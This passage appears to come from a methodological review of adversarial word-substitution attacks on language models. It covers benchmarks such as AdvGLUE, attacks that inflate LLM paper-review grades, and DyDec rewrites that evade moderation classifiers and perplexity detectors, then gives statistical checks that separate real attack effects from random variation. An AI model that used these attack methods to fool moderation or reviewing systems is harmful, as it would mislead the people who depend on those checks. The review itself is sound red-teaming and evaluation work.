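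|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 95.4 | 9.0 | 61.5 | 1.6 |
| BERT-Attack | 39.8 | 4.0 | 65.0 | 2.6 |
| Particle swarm with HowNet | 89.1 | 8.3 | 78.5 | 3.5 |

The paper's abstract attributes the loss of about 90% of the examples to changed meanings or misled annotators, but its more detailed analysis reports that automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the examples, either because they failed to fool the other models or because too many words had changed. A valid adversarial example can fail both filters. Of the texts that people labeled, 30% to 40% were removed because annotators disagreed and 20% to 30% because the label had changed. Human review therefore removed 50% to 70% of the texts it covered, which is a better estimate of how often the attacks produced unusable texts.

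DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, scored 60.9 on AdvGLUE and 92.7 on the original tasks, while a large BERT scored 33.7 and 85.8. AdvGLUE leaves out every text on which the word-level attacks failed, so its scores are not after-attack accuracies. Only 1,251 of its 4,978 test items come from the three attacks in the table. The rest have misspellings or mixed or sentence-level changes, or were written by people. On the TextFooler items alone, BERT scored 42.0% and DeBERTa 65.1%.

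Texts selected because they exploit weaknesses of BERT and RoBERTa may have little effect on a newer language model with different weaknesses. The newer model may therefore score well on these texts and still be vulnerable to a direct attack.

*DecodingTrust* (2023) introduced AdvGLUE++, an update of AdvGLUE built by attacking the newer open models Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-13B and StableVicuna-13B. On the texts built against Alpaca, GPT-4 averaged 55.6% accuracy and GPT-3.5 averaged 49.2%, about 32 and 30 percentage points lower than on unaltered texts. Success rates against GPT-3.5 ranged from 15.1% to 63.9%, depending on the attack used to make the texts.

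GPT-4's accuracy on one of the AdvGLUE++ tasks was 23.1%. Guessing would give at least 33% on any of these tasks, so some of the altered texts may well have the wrong label. The two models also failed to give a usable answer in 0.8% and 3.6% of cases, an error that a trained classifier cannot make.

### Language models that review papers

An attack on a language model that grades papers can use the grades as its score, even when the service hides the model's confidence. In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked four models to review machine-learning papers and grade eight aspects of each from 1 to 10. They first requested a review of each original paper and, because the papers are long, altered only wording that also appeared in the review. TextFooler and BERT-Attack targeted at most the 50 most important words and tried up to 15 candidates for each.

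The attacks aimed to raise the sum of the eight grades, and a rise of one point counted as a success. One printed set of grades adds up to 56 out of 80, so 57 would have been enough. These are the results on a collection of 523 conference papers:

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B | Mistral-Small-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, success rate (%) | 89 | 92 | 85 | 91 |
| TextFooler, average rise in points | 3.8 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
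| TextFooler, queries per paper | 47 | 52 | 58 | 58 |
| BERT-Attack, success rate (%) | 87 | 89 | 71 | 90 |
| BERT-Attack, average rise in points | 3.6 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| BERT-Attack, queries per paper | 54 | 56 | 56 | 66 |

Random variation could explain much of this. The models ran at a temperature of 0.3, so the same paper can receive a different total each time, and the search keeps the highest total it finds. If an unaltered paper had a 10% chance of gaining a point each time the model regraded it, it would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of gaining a point at least once in 20 regradings.

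The average rise could have the same cause. If repeated totals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest of 20 averages 3.7 points above the mean. Attacks that misspelled words, inserted punctuation or changed the style also had success rates of 77% to 92% on these papers. We would expect such different changes to give similar results if the search mostly exploits noise.

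Lin and colleagues reject this explanation because the difference between the original and altered grades was statistically significant. But their test compares the original grade with the best one the search found, and the best of many grades will usually beat a single grade even if the alterations have no effect. Grading the original as often as the attack queried the model, or grading the final altered paper several more times, would show whether the alterations affect the grade.

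Some of the substitutions also changed the content. In one sentence, BERT-Attack changed "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery". In the same sentence, TextFooler changed "The model" to "The paragon", which is odd but doesn't change the content.

### Moderation and fact-checking classifiers

In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B as prompted classifiers for spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false news. DyDec, the stronger of their two attacks on most datasets, uses language models to rewrite the text over up to eight rounds of feedback, with access only to the target's label. A language model must also rate the result as similar to the original. DyDec can rewrite whole sentences, so it tests more than synonym substitution.

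For comparison, they ran PromptAttack, an older method in which a language model follows fixed instructions to replace words with synonyms, add typos or paraphrase. These are the success rates in percent:

| Dataset | GPT-4o, DyDec | GPT-4o, PromptAttack | Llama-3-70B, DyDec | Llama-3-70B, PromptAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam | 51.5 | 1.0 | 63.5 | 0.0 |
| Hate speech | 96.8 | 0.0 | 98.9 | 1.1 |
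| Toxic comments | 75.0 | 0.0 | 86.0 | 0.0 |
| False news | 65.5 | 1.2 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Other spam | 47.4 | 0.0 | 61.3 | 0.0 |

PromptAttack almost never worked, even though Sultana and colleagues switched off its filters on similarity and the number of changed words. This suggests unguided small changes rarely fool these two models. The result does not show how well they would withstand a search through many combinations of synonyms.

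The DyDec rates are hard to interpret because many rewrites may have changed the correct label. Sultana and colleagues inspected the texts and found that hateful and toxic comments had often become less aggressive, spam had often lost its links and phone numbers, and some false news claims had gained a fictional setting. Changed labels could also explain why 68% to 100% of the successful texts fooled other classifiers.

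DyDec cost about 7 cents per text on GPT-4o, or $70 for a test of 1,000 texts. Its fluent output also evades perplexity detectors, one of the simpler kinds. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a perplexity detector missed at least 91% of DyDec's successful texts on every dataset.

### Word swaps in questions

In *Semantic-Preserving Prompt Hijacking*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) stayed closer to ordinary word substitution, replacing verbs and plural nouns in questions with words that BERT predicted. They report that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 47.5% to 15.0% for GPT-4o and from 27.5% to 2.5% for GPT-4.

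These figures are unreliable. The paper reports a sample of 1,000 questions per dataset, but the GSM8K accuracies of all nine models are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a sample of 40. The reported attack success rate of 90.9% against GPT-4 would then mean 10 of 11 questions. GPT-4o also scored no better on the original problems than a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, so the prompt or the grading may have been flawed. Replacing "sells" with "buys" in a mathematics problem can also change the correct answer.

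In the same study, larger models were not consistently more or less robust. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set, the attack succeeded on 9.9% of questions with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 42.9% with the 70-billion-parameter version. On another mathematics set, the rates were 46.1% for the smaller model and 17.1% for the larger one.

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*. They had Llama-3.3-70B rewrite each question once with synonyms and gave every model the same version. They did not search for damaging wordings, so the results measure sensitivity to one rewrite, not the worst case. The drops below are in percentage points, and the SQuAD figures count only exact matches to the reference answer.

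| Model | MMLU, original (%) | MMLU, drop | SQuAD, original (%) | SQuAD, drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0 | 9.3 | 74.9 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.9 | 8.8 | 86.6 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 85.5 | 9.4 | 71.1 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.4 | 9.3 | 82.3 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.8 | 8.1 | 72.3 | 5.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.0 | 7.0 | 75.4 | 3.4 |

On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, scores fell by an average of 7.7 points across all 23 models. Rearranging the sentences without changing the words lowered scores by only 1.6 points. Larger models were not clearly more robust. GPT-5-mini and Llama-3.2-3B both lost 12% of their correct answers.

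Kostić and colleagues conclude that language models rely heavily on surface wording. But the rewriting also changed the answer options. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct option "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities", and "Expectancy-value" became "Anticipation-benefit". The original phrases are names of theories, and a well-informed student might not recognise the replacements. If the rewriting spoiled a fixed share of the questions in this way, the scores of strong models of very different sizes would all fall by about the same amount, as they did. The drops were smaller on SQuAD, where the rewriting had to leave the answer in the passage unchanged.

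The newest models in these tests date from 2025, so the large drops and the low success rates may not apply to later ones.

### How much answers vary without an attack

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, measured how often nine open models gave the same answer under 24 settings, which included paraphrased prompts, different solved examples, different temperatures and added random strings. On IMDB, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and gave the same answer under all 24 settings for 81% to 94% of reviews. If errors had occurred at random under each setting, that share would have been 33% to 54%.

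The remaining 6% to 19% of reviews got a different answer at least once, although nobody had tried to fool the model. An "attack" that tried 24 harmless variants and kept any wrong answer could therefore succeed on up to that share of reviews. A tester should compare a real attack's success rate on a prompted sentiment model with this kind of baseline rather than with zero.

Model size sometimes affected consistency. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by one point in accuracy, but the larger model answered consistently on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%.

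Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that models become more consistent as they become more accurate, so researchers may not need to measure robustness as much once models do well on a task. They acknowledge that their tests did not include adversarial attacks. TextFooler's results are a reason for caution, because BERT was highly accurate on ordinary news items but still vulnerable to a search for damaging word substitutions.

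### Separating an effect from run-to-run variation

A tester can separate the effect of the words from random variation as follows:

1. Record the exact model version, the date, the temperature and the full prompt, and keep them fixed.
2. Query each original text about ten times. Report texts whose label varies as a separate group, since an attack on them can succeed by luck.
3. Run the attack, and save the altered text it ends with.
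4. Send the original and the altered text ten more times each, in mixed order. Count a success only if the model usually gets the original right and the altered text wrong.
5. As a control, repeat the search with the same number of queries but with harmless changes, such as an extra space.

Step 4 needs new answers because the search selected the old ones for being wrong. If the model gets the original text right nine times out of ten and the altered text right two times out of ten, chance would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. If it gets the altered text right seven times out of ten, chance could explain the difference.

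Suppose an attack on 1,000 texts finds a wrong answer for 400, but only 250 of those are usually wrong on the new runs. The control search finds 120 wrong answers, and 20 of them pass the same check. The altered words then account for roughly 230 successes, or 23% of the texts, rather than the 40% found in the original search. The new runs add 20 calls per text, or 20,000 in all. People still have to check that the 250 altered texts kept their labels.

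### Comparing two prompts

A fair comparison of two prompts uses the same texts for both. Only texts that the model gets right with one prompt and wrong with the other can then reveal a difference. McNemar's test, which Kostić and colleagues used, counts them. If b texts go from right to wrong and c go from wrong to right, the test computes

(b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose a reworded prompt lowers accuracy on 1,000 texts from 90% to 88%. If 30 texts became wrong and 10 became right, the value is 400/40 = 10, which is clear evidence of a drop. If 110 became wrong and 90 became right, the value is 400/200 = 2, and the same two-point drop could be chance. Random answers tend to add to both b and c, so they make small real differences harder to detect.

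The test assumes that the tester chose both prompts in advance. After a search for the worst wording, the selected prompt needs a new set of texts. Several other conditions matter as well:

- Use several wordings of each type of prompt. A single example cannot show that, say, prompts with a role such as "You are a film critic" are more fragile than plain ones.
- Give both prompts the same solved examples in the same order.
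- Don't let the attack replace the label words. If "positive" becomes "favourable" in the instruction, the model may answer "favourable", and a program that looks for "positive" will record an error.
- Count answers without a usable label separately from wrong labels.
- When comparing models, attack each one directly with the same number of queries, because prompts built against one model often have little effect on another.
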